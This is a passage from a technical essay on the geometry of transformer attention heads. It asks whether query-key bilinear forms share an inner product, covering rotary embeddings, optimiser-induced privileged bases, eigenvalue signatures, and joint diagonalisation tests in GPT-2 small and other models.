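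Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, use a change of coordinates to remove W_Q. They stack the query matrices of all the heads in a layer into a matrix A, which is d by d in GPT-2 small, and assume that A is invertible. In the new coordinates, the query weights are A A^(-1) = I. The first head then takes coordinates 1 to 64 of the stream as its query, the second takes 65 to 128, and so on. As in the coordinates described in the previous section, the heads of a layer read their queries from mutually orthogonal subspaces.

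Karbevski and Mijoski prove that this works for any single layer of a transformer without normalisation, provided the embedding and output matrices are separate. Doing it in every layer is harder because each layer needs its own A, while the skip connections carry the stream forward in the old coordinates. They prove that it works in every layer for two special architectures. In one, the only skip connections are around attention, so each MLP can convert the stream to the next layer's coordinates. In the other, all layers share the same weights and can use the same A. With LayerNorm, the MLP would have to reproduce a nonlinear function that a standard MLP can't represent exactly.

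They then trained GPT-style models from scratch with W_Q fixed to the identity in all 12 layers, keeping LayerNorm and every skip connection. No theorem covers this case. After about 29.5 billion tokens, the model without query matrices matched the standard model's validation loss of 2.944 with 8% fewer non-embedding parameters. Standard models cut to a similar size reached 2.955 and 2.956. Using the saved parameters for larger MLPs lowered the loss to 2.929.

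The comparison slightly favours the new design because Karbevski and Mijoski raised the peak learning rate for their own models to 2.7 to 3.7 times the standard value and halved the attention scale, but trained the baselines at the standard rate. They also haven't repeated the runs with other seeds. Still, the heads in each layer of their models read their queries from orthogonal blocks of coordinates, and gains can't change that because they only stretch each axis. So an ordinary model of this size doesn't seem to need any overlap between its query subspaces to reach a similar loss.

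### Rotary embeddings turn one form into many

RoPE acts inside the head and puts no further restriction on A. It pairs up the n coordinates of the queries and keys into n/2 planes and rotates each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different frequency for each plane. Only the difference t between the two positions affects the score, so the head has a family of forms,

B(t) = W_Q^T R(t) W_K,

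where R(t) contains the rotations. Under a change of coordinates on the stream, each B(t) transforms in the same way as B.

The rotations R(t) reduce the freedom to change coordinates in head space. Replacing W_Q by L W_Q and W_K by L^(-T) W_K gives W_Q^T L^T R(t) L^(-T) W_K. For full-rank weights, this equals B(t) at every t only if L^T commutes with every R(t). When the frequencies differ, L must act on each plane separately, and the only matrices that commute with rotations of a plane are rotations multiplied by a scale. In each plane, queries and keys therefore turn by the same angle, and the keys are divided by the factor that multiplies the queries. With n = 64, there are 32 planes with an angle and a scale each, so L has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

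The ignored subspaces don't depend on t, but the singular value decomposition does. In an example derived here with a single plane, let W_Q = W_K = diag(2, 1). Then B(0) = diag(4, 1), so the first coordinate is strongest. At a distance t where the plane has turned by 90 degrees, B(t) = [0 −2; 2 0]. Both singular values are then 2, so no direction is strongest.

*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes keeping a single decomposition per head by leaving W_Q^T W_K fixed and moving the rotation into the token vectors. Each activation x is replaced by a vector whose ordinary query equals the rotated query of x. Many vectors satisfy this because W_Q has an ignored subspace, so the method uses the pseudoinverse of W_Q to pick the shortest one under the dot product. Any of these vectors gives the correct scores, but the transformed tokens and the single decomposition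 both depend on M.

Some models also normalise each query and key before taking their dot product. This divides the score by |W_Q x| and |W_K y|, so the score is no longer a bilinear form in the normalised stream. The score also now depends on lengths in the head space, which rules out every L that distorts them.

### A measure of how much position matters

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses the family B(t) to measure how strongly position could affect a head. The measure is

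ρ = the average over t of ‖B(t) − B(0)‖² / ‖B(0)‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and t takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If ρ = 0, the head's scores don't depend on distance at any of these values of t.

Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head on repeated sequences of random tokens. The rank correlations were −0.74 in SmolLM2-135M, −0.71 in TinyLlama-1.1B, −0.55 in SmolLM2-1.7B and −0.59 in Mistral-7B. In every model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, and in TinyLlama they were among the lowest 7%. Bento attributes this to induction heads matching content, and concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The correlations support a strong tendency, but they can't establish that a low ρ is necessary.

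Bento calls ρ basis-invariant, and the remaining changes of basis in the head space do leave it unchanged, because they don't change B(t). But ρ depends on the coordinates of the residual stream because, like a composition score, it uses the Frobenius norm. In an example derived here, let W_Q = W_K = I in two dimensions, with one distance at which the plane turns by 90 degrees. Then B(t) − B(0) = [−1 −1; 1 −1], and ρ = 4/2 = 2. After the change of coordinates A = diag(1, 1/3), the difference becomes [−1 −3; 3 −9] and B(0) becomes diag(1, 9), so ρ falls to 100/82, or about 1.22. This A isn't allowed if the normaliser is left unchanged, and rotations don't change ρ. But folding in the gains changes ρ in the same way as this A does.

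Bento also proposes the commutator of B and W_O W_V as an invariant. One of its two terms, B W_O W_V, is the composition of two heads and makes sense in any coordinates. The other, W_O W_V B, applies a matrix that acts on activations to a readout, so it makes sense only with an inner product.

The correlations still hold for the models in their stored coordinates. But ρ might predict less well in other coordinates, so it matters how training produces the stored ones.

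### How training picks coordinates

Anthropic's study of privileged bases found that strong features don't spread over all the coordinates of the stream, as they would if the choice of rotation were arbitrary. In a 200-million-parameter model with d = 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. Anthropic measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The kurtosis across an activation's coordinates was far above 3, but rotating the activations randomly brought it to almost exactly 3.

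Replacing LayerNorm with a version that works identically in every orthonormal basis didn't remove the outliers. Anthropic then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, so transformers don't need special coordinates to work. When every layer used the same rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. Numerical precision was therefore an unlikely cause, which left the Adam optimizer as the main remaining candidate.

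Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring each coordinate of a gradient and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates leave Adam's behaviour unchanged, and RMSNorm with separate gains permits the same changes. By contrast, *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026) proves for convolutional networks that gradient descent with momentum and two newer optimisers, Muon and Shampoo, give the same result in every orthonormal basis.

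Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion by training a 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories with each kind of optimiser. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent and momentum. They call the result conclusive. It comes from one small model, and the gradient-descent run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but the contrast is large and fits Anthropic's explanation.

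Singh found a similar effect in the head space. He trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two copies in each pair started with the same function, but one had the queries and keys of each head rotated. The copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end their products W_Q^T W_K differed by 56% in relative Frobenius norm. So although changing the head-space coordinates of a given model leaves B unchanged, the B that Adam learns depends on the coordinates in which training began.

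These results show that training gives the stored axes a special role, but that role does not determine an inner product, because every diagonal M keeps the axes orthogonal, whatever relative lengths it gives them.

Weight decay does depend on lengths. It pulls training towards small values of ‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖², again with the Frobenius norm. Without RoPE, many pairs of matrices give the same B, and the cheapest pair can be found as follows (derived here). Write the singular value decomposition as B = U Σ V^T. The sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, satisfies

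tr(U^T B V) = tr((W_Q U)^T (W_K V)) ≤ ‖W_Q U‖ ‖W_K V‖ ≤ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ≤ ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²).

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second holds because U and V have orthonormal columns, and the third holds because a product is at most half the sum of the squares. Choosing W_Q = Σ^(1/2) U^T and W_K = Σ^(1/2) V^T, padded with zero rows if B has rank below n, turns all three inequalities into equalities. The smallest possible penalty for a given B is therefore twice its nuclear norm, so the penalty favours forms with few large singular values. Singh also describes weight decay as favouring low rank.

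The nuclear norm depends on M. In the previous section, rescaling one coordinate turned diag(2, 1) into diag(2, 9), which raises the nuclear norm from 3 to 11 without changing any score. The weight decay penalty can therefore differ between coordinate systems that give the same function, even in a model without normalisation, although rotations don't change it. When the gains are separate parameters, weight decay applies to W_Q and not to W_Q G, so the inner product it uses on the stream is M = G², which varies by layer.

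With RoPE, scale can move between a head's queries and keys only within each plane. The smallest penalty is then twice a sum over planes, where each term is the norm of the plane's two query rows times the norm of its two key rows. This sum is at least the nuclear norm of B(0).

### Does normalisation supply the inner product?

Once the gains are folded into the weights, every change of coordinates that an RMSNorm model permits preserves the dot product up to scale. Yao and colleagues require a claim about a model's function to hold under every change the architecture permits, and claims about angles between heads and the usual singular vectors then meet that condition. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, go further and propose describing tokens by their dot products with one another, which rotations leave unchanged. They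 acknowledge that LayerNorm and RoPE reduce the symmetries of their idealised model.

The largest singular value of the folded form, σ_1, limits how high any pair of tokens can score, as derived here. RMSNorm gives every activation length √d before the gains, so the maximum score is dσ_1/√n. A pair of activations along the leading singular vectors reaches this limit, which is 96σ_1 when d = 768 and n = 64. With RoPE, each distance t has its own limit. The same reasoning doesn't work for the unfolded form, because activations no longer lie on a sphere after the gains stretch them.

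But this limit is a maximum over every direction on the sphere, including directions that no text produces. Outlier coordinates put the limit far above the values that real text reaches. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 times as large as each of the others, it contributes 400/1,679, or about 24%, of the squared length, whether or not any head uses it.

The normaliser also uses a token's length only to set a single scale factor for that token. For a head without RoPE, the score is proportional to x^T B y / (|x||y|), and the architecture doesn't tie B to the dot product that defines the lengths |x| and |y|. Suppose that, before division by the lengths, the score of every head in a two-dimensional model is a multiple of x1y1 + 100x2y2. The heads then all compare tokens with M = diag(1, 100), while the normaliser measures them with M = I. Changing coordinates to x' = (x1, 10x2) would turn the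 heads' inner product into the identity, but the normaliser's into diag(1, 1/100).

The factor of 100 between the two inner products is therefore part of the model's function, and no change of coordinates removes it. The dot product is the right choice for finding how high a head's scores can go. But using it to decide whether two heads treat the same directions as orthogonal assumes that the heads compare tokens the way the normaliser measures them, and that assumption has to be checked against the forms B.

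## What would it mean for heads to share an inner product, and how many heads would show it?

A claim that heads share an inner product is worth checking only if their query-key forms could show it to be false. Some natural versions of the claim hold for almost any weights, because M has d(d + 1)/2 adjustable entries (295,296 in GPT-2 small) and a few heads don't constrain them enough. The question here is whether the forms alone determine an M, so this section doesn't use the normaliser's dot product, and A can be any invertible matrix.

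### The standard form of a head

Take a head whose n query readouts and n key readouts are all linearly independent, which requires 2n ≤ d. We can use the values of these readouts as coordinates of the residual stream. Call them q_1, …, q_n and k_1, …, k_n, and choose the other d − 2n coordinates in any way that keeps the change invertible. The score of x against y is then

q_1(x) k_1(y) + q_2(x) k_2(y) + … + q_n(x) k_n(y).

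The standard form of a head, derived here, is the matrix B = [0 I 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 0], where I is the n by n identity. Every head with independent readouts and the same n and d has this matrix in suitable coordinates. Its nonzero singular values all equal 1, and its eigenvalues are all zero because B² = 0. A single head therefore gives no reason to prefer one metric over another.

For example, the toy head from the first section, with W_Q = (1, 2) and W_K = (3, 1), has standard coordinates q = x1 + 2x2 and k = 3x1 + x2. In these coordinates, the activation (1, 1) becomes (3, 4), and (2, 1) becomes (4, 7). The score is the first coordinate of (3, 4) times the second coordinate of (4, 7), which is 3 × 7 = 21, as before.

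With RoPE, the score in these coordinates is q(x)^T R(t) k(y), where R(t) is the same for every head in the model, so the standard form covers the whole family B(t). Bento uses ρ, a measure of positional influence, to predict induction heads. In standard coordinates, ρ is the average of 2(1 − cos θ) over the rotation planes and distances, where θ is the angle of rotation, so it does not depend on the individual head. The differences in ρ between heads therefore come from how each head's readouts lie relative to the dot product of the stored coordinates.

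### Why half of the eigenvalues are negative

The standard form gives a short proof of the result, mentioned earlier, that the symmetric part S = ½(B + B^T) has exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues. The precise condition in the theorem that O'Desky proves is that the stacked map, which sends x to its query and key together, has full rank 2n. In standard coordinates, each term of the score of x against itself is then a difference of two squares:

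q_i k_i = ¼(q_i + k_i)² − ¼(q_i − k_i)².

There are n such terms, so there are n positive squares and n negative ones. By Sylvester's law of inertia, these two counts are the same in every coordinate system.

Low rank alone does not force this balance. O'Desky points out that a symmetric positive semidefinite B of rank n (one for which x^T B x is never negative) has n positive eigenvalues and no negative ones. The query and key maps of such a head have the same row space, so its stacked map has rank n instead of 2n.

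The 9,512 heads in his survey come from models that include GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM, a small Pythia model and Mistral Small 24B. The head dimensions are 64, 80 and 128, and the models encode position in three ways. For the two RoPE models, he used the form at distance zero. Since the theorem makes the balance automatic for independent readouts, the survey's empirical finding is that the query and key readouts remained independent in every head after training.

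The theorem also corrects an earlier reading of one GPT-2 head. Migliarini found 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in absolute value, and suggested that negative eigenvalues made the head suppress attention to its own token. O'Desky notes that the head has 64 negative eigenvalues and 64 positive ones, like every other head in that model. The number of negative eigenvalues therefore can't explain what is unusual about this head. Their sizes might explain it, but they depend on the inner product.

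### The profile of a head

To describe the sizes, O'Desky scales B to a Frobenius norm of 1 and splits it into S and an antisymmetric part T = ½(B − B^T). He then lists the positive eigenvalues of S and the absolute values of the negative ones, both in decreasing order, and pairs them off. The profile consists of four non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

- the antisymmetric share, ‖T‖²
- the paired share, which is twice the dot product of the two lists
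- the positive surplus, which adds up the squared differences for pairs where the positive eigenvalue is larger
- the negative surplus, which does the same for pairs where the negative one is larger

Randomly initialised heads cluster tightly around the profile (½, ½, 0, 0), but trained heads spread out. O'Desky calls a head Type II if the two surpluses make up at most 2% of the squared norm of S, and otherwise classifies it as positive or negative by the larger surplus. Of all the heads, 57.4% were positive, 14.1% were negative and 28.5% were Type II. The mix varied greatly between models. The three types were almost equally common in GPT-2 small, while in OPT-350m 78.9% of heads were positive and 0.3% were negative.

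In thirteen of the fourteen models, the profiles were also close to those of rank-one forms, although the trained forms were far from rank one. O'Desky explains this in part by noting that a head's positive and negative eigenvalues, when sorted, are roughly proportional, with a median relative error of 0.13. He proves that large random symmetric matrices with this property have profiles that approach the rank-one pattern, but he doesn't know why trained heads have the property.

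The standard form shows how much the profile depends on coordinates. In its own standard coordinates, every head has the profile (½, ½, 0, 0), exactly where random heads cluster. We can also move it elsewhere. Pick a number t between −1 and 1, and choose coordinates in which the query readouts are orthonormal, the key readouts are orthonormal, and each key readout has cosine t with its own query readout and 0 with the others. Such coordinates exist because an invertible matrix can turn any 2n independent readouts into any other 2n. Up to a common factor, S then has n eigenvalues equal to (1 + t)/2 and n equal to −(1 − t)/2. For positive t, the profile is

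(½(1 − t²), ½(1 − t²), t², 0),

and for negative t the last two numbers trade places. These are the rank-one profiles, apart from the two endpoints. At t = 0.5 a head has a positive surplus, and at t = −0.5 the same head has a negative one.

A profile therefore describes a head together with the dot product of the stored coordinates. The pattern across trained heads still reflects something about training, since random heads don't show it. It could mean that training ties heads to that dot product to some degree. But O'Desky leaves normalisation out of his analysis, and folding its gains into the weights could change the profiles.

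### Six heads, and twelve

Several heads can be put in standard form at once. H heads have 2Hn readouts, and if these are all independent, we can use them as coordinates, giving each head its own block of 2n. This requires 2Hn ≤ d, which allows up to six heads in GPT-2 small, since 2 × 6 × 64 = 768. Six generic heads therefore contain no more information about a metric than one does. "Generic" means that the weights satisfy no special equation, such as a linear dependence between readouts. This holds whether the six heads come from one layer or from six.

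A similar effect arises when comparing activations from different networks. Yao and colleagues cite a result from Kornblith and others about similarity measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear change. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are sampled inputs, and both sets of activations have full rank, such a measure can't be used to distinguish any two networks. In both cases, there are so few vectors relative to the dimension that a change of coordinates can place them anywhere.

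In some models, it takes more than a full layer of heads to show a shared inner product. Mistral Small has 32 query heads per layer but 8 sets of keys, each used by four heads. With n = 128, a layer has 4,096 query readouts and 1,024 key readouts, for a total of 5,120, which is exactly d. If all 5,120 are independent, all 32 heads reach a standard arrangement at once, and it is the same one in every layer. The signature result shows that readouts are independent within each head, but not whether they are independent across a layer.

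In GPT-2 small, a full layer of twelve heads has 1,536 query and key readouts, too many to serve as coordinates of a 768-dimensional stream. We can count how many numbers a change of coordinates leaves undetermined. A d by d matrix of rank n has 2nd − n² free parameters, because W_Q and W_K have 2nd entries and the head-space freedom uses up n². That gives 94,208 per head and 1,130,496 for the layer. A change of coordinates can absorb d² = 589,824 of them, which leaves

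d² − nd = 540,672.

Another way to get this number is to use the layer's 768 query readouts as coordinates, as in the models that Karbevski and Mijoski trained. That leaves only the key weights to describe, a 768 by 768 matrix. Each head can still change coordinates within its own block of 64, which removes 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 parameters, or nd.

A metric M has 295,296 parameters, fewer than the independent numbers in a layer, so a layer's weights can rule out a shared metric. Whether they do depends on how many equations a given definition of "sharing" imposes on M. Generic heads will usually fail to satisfy all the equations if there are more of them than M has parameters. If there are fewer, some M often works, though not always, because M must also be positive definite.

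### Four versions of the claim

The statement that heads share M could mean any of the following:

(a) Similarity. Each head scores two activations by how similar they are under M, so B is symmetric and positive semidefinite.

(b) Equal strengths. Relative to M, the nonzero singular values of each head are all equal.

(c) Separate subspaces. Different heads read from subspaces that are orthogonal under M.

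(d) A common basis. There is one invertible matrix F such that B_h = F D_h F^T for every head h, with D_h diagonal.

A change of coordinates can't change whether any of the four versions is true. Version (a) can be checked directly on B in any coordinates, and the other three assert that some M or F exists, which transforms along with B. Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest family of coordinate changes under which it survives, and by that standard all four are as strong as possible. But a claim can survive every change of coordinates because nearly every set of heads satisfies it, so we have to check each version for that separately.

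### Similarity

Suppose a head projects both activations onto a subspace, using a projection that is orthogonal under M, and then takes their inner product under M. Swapping the two activations would not change the score, and an activation's score with itself would never be negative. B would therefore be symmetric and positive semidefinite.

The signature result rules this out, since a positive semidefinite form has no negative eigenvalues and each of the 9,512 heads in the survey has at least 64. The test needs only one head. The result holds for every choice of M, because the signature doesn't depend on M.

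A head could still come close to satisfying the claim. In an example derived here, W_Q = (1, 0.1) and W_K = (1, 0). The eigenvalues of S are about 1.0025 and −0.0025, so the head is almost a similarity score. If we measure the second coordinate in units ten times as large, the readouts become (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the eigenvalues become about 1.21 and −0.21. The choice of inner product therefore affects how close a head comes to satisfying the claim, but not whether it satisfies it exactly.

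In stored coordinates, most trained heads are more symmetric than random weights would be. O'Desky computed the symmetric part's share of the squared norm of B. For random weights the expected share is ½ + 1/(2d), barely more than half. Depending on the model, between 76% and 99% of heads exceeded that value, and some heads were almost entirely symmetric. These percentages don't measure how far above the value the heads were. In standard coordinates the share is exactly half for every head.

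Even if every head's form were symmetric and positive semidefinite, that alone would not be evidence of a common metric. Each form would be W_h^T W_h for some n by d matrix W_h. If the readouts in these matrices were independent, we could use them as coordinates. Every head in a layer of GPT-2 small would then compare activations by the ordinary dot product on its own block of 64 coordinates, so the shared M would exist automatically.

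### Equal strengths

Under the second version, a head gives equal weight to all the directions it reads, and any ranking of them in the stored coordinates comes from measuring with the wrong M. If M is fixed in advance, we can test this on a single head. For M = I, O'Desky reports the participation ratio, (Σσ_i²)²/Σσ_i⁴, which equals n when all n singular values are equal and is close to 1 when one is much larger than the rest. Every head has n of at least 64, but the median ratio over all heads is 48.5, so at least half of the heads have unequal singular values under the ordinary dot product.

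If M is free, the claim is much harder to contradict. Relative to M, the squares of a head's nonzero singular values are the eigenvalues of the product

(W_Q M^(-1) W_Q^T)(W_K M^(-1) W_K^T).

They all equal σ² exactly when the second factor is σ² times the inverse of the first. Both factors are symmetric n by n matrices, so this condition gives n(n + 1)/2 equations. One of them fixes σ, which leaves 2,079 per head in GPT-2 small.

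Rescaling M doesn't affect whether singular values are equal, so M has 295,295 useful parameters, enough to satisfy the equations of 142 heads. By this count, the 143rd head is the first that could contradict the claim, so a test would need almost all of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. When the heads in a layer have d query readouts between them, the number of layers needed for a test is roughly the number of heads per layer.

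The count doesn't guarantee that a suitable M exists, because the equations aren't linear and M must be positive definite. We can be sure of one only for up to six heads, where the standard form applies. Heads that read every dimension of the stream constrain M much more. In two dimensions with n = 2, take the forms diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2). For a symmetric positive definite form, the singular values are equal only if M is a multiple of the form, so the two heads can't share a metric. But a head of GPT-2 small reads only 64 of 768 dimensions for its queries and 64 for its keys, so the heads rarely constrain the same entries of M.

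### Separate subspaces

Two heads g and h read their queries from subspaces that are orthogonal under M when W_(Q,g) M^(-1) W_(Q,h)^T = 0. The claim can apply only within a layer, because 768 dimensions can hold at most twelve mutually orthogonal subspaces of dimension 64.

As shown earlier, a layer with independent query readouts always satisfies the claim for queries alone. To write down a suitable M, stack the query matrices of all H heads into one matrix W_Q, and suppose first that Hn = d. Setting M = W_Q^T W_Q gives

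W_Q M^(-1) W_Q^T = I,

so the blocks that compare different heads are all zero. If Hn < d, we can add further readouts to complete the matrix. This M is not the only one that works. Each head can have any inner product on its own block of query coordinates, which leaves 12 × 2,080 = 24,960 free parameters in GPT-2 small.

The claim becomes substantial when the same M must also fit a second layer. Each layer has 66 pairs of heads, and each pair gives 64 × 64 equations, for a total of 270,336 per layer. Satisfying the first layer's equations leaves M only 24,960 free parameters for the second layer's, so no single M fits two generic layers.

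Keys have the same effect within one layer. If the key subspaces of different heads must also be orthogonal, that adds another 270,336 equations, for a total of 540,672. This equals the number of parameters the layer had left after a change of coordinates. Generic heads can't satisfy all these equations unless 2Hn ≤ d, in which case they can do so by again using all their readouts as coordinates.

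Having fewer equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a shared inner product. For example, if two heads in two dimensions have the query readouts (1, 0) and (0, 1), orthogonality of the queries forces M^(-1) = diag(a, b), with a and b positive. If the key readouts are (1, 1) and (1, 2), orthogonality of the keys adds only one equation in these two unknowns, a + 2b = 0, but no positive numbers satisfy it. If the key readouts are instead (1, 1) and (1, −1), the equation becomes a = b, which has positive solutions.

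*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) examines the principal components of trained query and key matrices and their products, and concludes that heads learn to focus on the same subspaces. Principal components rely on the dot product, so this is evidence against separate subspaces when M = I. Another M could still separate the query subspaces of a layer.

### A common basis

In the fourth version, the columns of F are d readouts f_1, …, f_d that all heads share. Each head computes a weighted sum of the products f_i(x) f_i(y), and heads differ only in their weights. Le and Nguyen (2020), in *Simultaneous diagonalization via congruence of Hermitian matrices*, show why this amounts to a shared inner product. They prove that real symmetric matrices C_1, …, C_m have such a basis exactly when some positive definite X satisfies

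C_i X C_j = C_j X C_i for every pair i, j.

With X = M^(-1), the condition means that the matrices M^(-1) C_i commute, so they share a set of eigenvectors that are orthogonal under M.

Finding the basis would not determine M, because M = F F^T satisfies the condition and so does F Λ F^T for any diagonal Λ with positive entries. A common basis fixes which directions are orthogonal, but not their 768 lengths.

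Two forms are often too few for a test, because if one of them is positive definite, some basis makes both diagonal. To find it, we choose coordinates in which the positive definite form is the identity, then rotate until the other is diagonal, which leaves the identity unchanged. *Simultaneous diagonalization via congruence* (Gomes, 2026) gives the general condition for a family of symmetric matrices that contains a positive definite A_0. Such a family is diagonal in a common basis exactly when A_i A_0^(-1) A_j is symmetric for every i and j. This always holds for A_0 and A_1 alone, so it can fail only with three or more forms. For example, A_0 = I and A_1 = diag(1, 2) are both diagonal already, but adding A_2 = [2 1; 1 2] violates the condition, because A_1 A_2 = [2 1; 2 4] is not symmetric.

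Attention heads differ from this case in two ways. First, F D_h F^T is symmetric, and no head in the survey has a symmetric form. If B were symmetric, S would equal B and have rank n, but S has rank 2n. Taken literally, version (d) therefore fails even on a single head, as (a) does. An analyst can instead apply it to the symmetric parts, but this ignores whatever the antisymmetric parts contribute to the scores.

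The second difference is that these symmetric parts are never positive definite, so even two of them can fail to be diagonal in a common basis. Le and Nguyen discuss the pair C_1 = [0 1; 1 1] and C_2 = [1 1; 1 0]. The eigenvalues of C_1^(-1) C_2 are (1 ± i√3)/2, which aren't real, so no real basis makes both forms diagonal. Both can come from attention heads with n = 1. A head with W_Q = (0, 1) and W_K = (2, 1) has symmetric part C_1, and a head with W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (1, 2) has symmetric part C_2.

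These two heads fail because their stream has only two dimensions. In GPT-2 small, six generic heads have a common basis, which we can get from their standard form by using q_i + k_i and q_i − k_i as coordinates. Seven generic heads don't. Each head's symmetric part has rank 128, so in a common basis it would give nonzero weight to 128 readouts. Seven heads would need 896, but the basis has only 768, so at least two heads would have to use the same readout. That readout would lie in the span of each head's query and key readouts, but two generic 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have only the zero vector in common.

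So version (d), applied to symmetric parts, is a strong claim about any seven heads. For a full layer, each shared readout would have to serve two heads on average. Testing whether the spans of two heads intersect doesn't require an inner product, and an exact intersection would be a striking regularity in trained weights.

When heads share keys, the architecture rules out a common basis, as derived here. Suppose two heads have the same keys, and their queries and those keys are all independent. The readouts that both heads use must then span the shared key readouts, which leaves n other readouts for the first head. An activation whose key is zero scores zero against itself. In the common basis, this score is a weighted sum of the squares of the n other readouts. Those readouts can take any values on such activations, so all n weights must be zero. The symmetric part would then have rank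 at most n, but its rank is 2n. A failure of version (d) in Mistral Small would therefore not be evidence about what the model had learned.

We could keep the antisymmetric parts by giving queries and keys separate bases, B_h = F D_h G^T. A full layer of GPT-2 small then satisfies the claim automatically if its 768 query readouts are independent and its 768 key readouts are too. The query readouts are the columns of F, the key readouts are the columns of G, and D_h selects the 64 of each that belong to head h. The claim can fail only once a thirteenth head is added to the layer's twelve. Two unrelated bases would also suggest two metrics, one for queries and one for keys.

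### How much data each version needs

The following table gives the results for GPT-2 small when M is free. "Always true" assumes generic weights.

| Version | Always true for | Can fail from |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Similarity | No heads | One head |
| (b) Equal strengths | Six heads | About 143 heads, by the parameter count |
| (c) Separate subspaces, queries only | One layer | Two layers |
| (c) Separate subspaces, queries and keys | Six heads | One layer |
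| (d) Common basis, symmetric parts | Six heads | Seven heads |
| (d) Separate bases for queries and keys | One layer | Thirteen heads |

The most useful tests are therefore (c) with queries and keys together and (d) on symmetric parts. Both can fail within a single layer, and the survey hasn't refuted either. Tests that combine layers must use the forms with the gains folded in.

No trained model will satisfy any of these equations exactly, so a practical test has to measure how closely the heads satisfy them. The usual measure of error, the Frobenius norm, depends on the coordinates. The test also needs a comparison with random heads of the same shape, with a separate M fitted to them, because fitting M will reduce the error for random heads too.

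## Can joint diagonalisation recover a shared basis?

If a set of heads shares a basis, we can compute it from their query-key forms alone, and two forms are usually enough. Joint diagonalisation is the general method for finding one basis in which several matrices are exactly or nearly diagonal. Researchers in signal processing use it to separate mixed signals, for example to remove artefacts from recordings of brain activity. For attention heads, it means finding an invertible matrix F such that B_h = F D_h F^T for every head h, where D_h is diagonal. The columns of F are readouts that all the heads share, and the diagonal entries of D_h are the weights of those readouts in head h.

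### Two heads give a basis and a third tests it

If B_1 is invertible, then

B_1^(-1) B_2 = F^(-T) D_1^(-1) F^(-1) F D_2 F^T = F^(-T) (D_1^(-1) D_2) F^T.

The right-hand side is an eigenvalue decomposition. Its eigenvectors are the columns of F^(-T), which are activations, and its eigenvalues are the ratios of the second head's weights to the first head's. Because B_1^(-1) B_2 maps activations to activations, these ratios are the same in every coordinate system.

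In an example derived here, let B_1 = [3 2; 2 2] and B_2 = [4 1; 1 1]. Then B_1^(-1) B_2 = [3 0; −2.5 0.5], which has eigenvalues 3 and 1/2 and eigenvectors v_1 = (1, −1) and v_2 = (0, 1). These are the columns of F^(-T), so F = [1 1; 0 1], and the shared readouts are x1 and x1 + x2. The weights are D_1 = diag(1, 2) and D_2 = diag(3, 1), which means that the two heads compute the scores

x1y1 + 2(x1 + x2)(y1 + y2) and 3x1y1 + (x1 + x2)(y1 + y2).

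B_1 is positive definite, so the first two heads would have a common basis for any symmetric B_2. The third head is the first that could fail to share it. It shares the basis if v_1^T B_3 v_2 = 0. For B_3 = [0 1; 1 1] this number is 0, and the head's weights are −1 and 1. For B_3 = [1 0; 0 −1] it is 1, so the head does not share the basis. The ratios 3 and 1/2 differ, so the first two heads have only one common basis, up to the order and length of its axes, and no other basis would work for all three heads.

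*Derandomization and absolute reconstruction for sums of powers of linear forms* (2019) gives a test for complex symmetric matrices when the first, B_1, is invertible. A common basis exists exactly when the matrices B_1^(-1) B_h all commute and each is diagonalisable. For a real basis, their eigenvalues must also be real.

### The lengths of the axes

A common basis does not determine the lengths of its axes, because M can be F Λ F^T for any diagonal Λ with positive entries λ_i. The squared length of v_i under M is λ_i, and a head's singular values relative to M are the absolute values of its weights, each divided by the corresponding λ_i.

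The choice of Λ can therefore change which direction is strongest. With Λ = I, the first head's singular values are 1 and 2, so its second axis is stronger. With Λ = diag(1, 4), they are 1 and 0.5, so its first axis is stronger. Readouts that mix the axes also change direction. The readout x2 corresponds to the vector (−1, 2) when Λ = I and to (−1, 1.25) when Λ = diag(1, 4).

Comparisons between heads on a single axis don't depend on Λ. The second head's weight is three times the first head's on the readout x1 and half the first head's on x1 + x2, whichever lengths we choose.

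### Rotating towards a common basis

Trained heads won't share a basis exactly, and even a tiny change to the matrices can destroy a shared basis. *A randomized algorithm for simultaneously diagonalizing symmetric matrices by congruence* (He and Kressner, 2024) gives the example of [0 1; 1 ε] and [0 1; 1 0], which have a common basis when ε = 0 but not for any other ε. An algorithm for real data therefore has to make the matrices as close to diagonal as possible.

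Most joint diagonalisation algorithms take symmetric matrices, so an analyst would give them the symmetric parts S_h = ½(B_h + B_h^T). A common objective is to minimise the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of V S_h V^T over all heads, where the matrix V is an estimate of F^(-1).

Cardoso and Souloumiac's method minimises this sum over orthogonal matrices V. It is a Jacobi method, meaning it rotates one pair of axes at a time. *Randomized Joint Diagonalization of Symmetric Matrices* (2022) notes that the best angle for each rotation has a closed form. Ziehe, Laskov and colleagues use the method as a benchmark in *A Fast Algorithm for Joint Diagonalization with Non-orthogonal Transformations* (2004).

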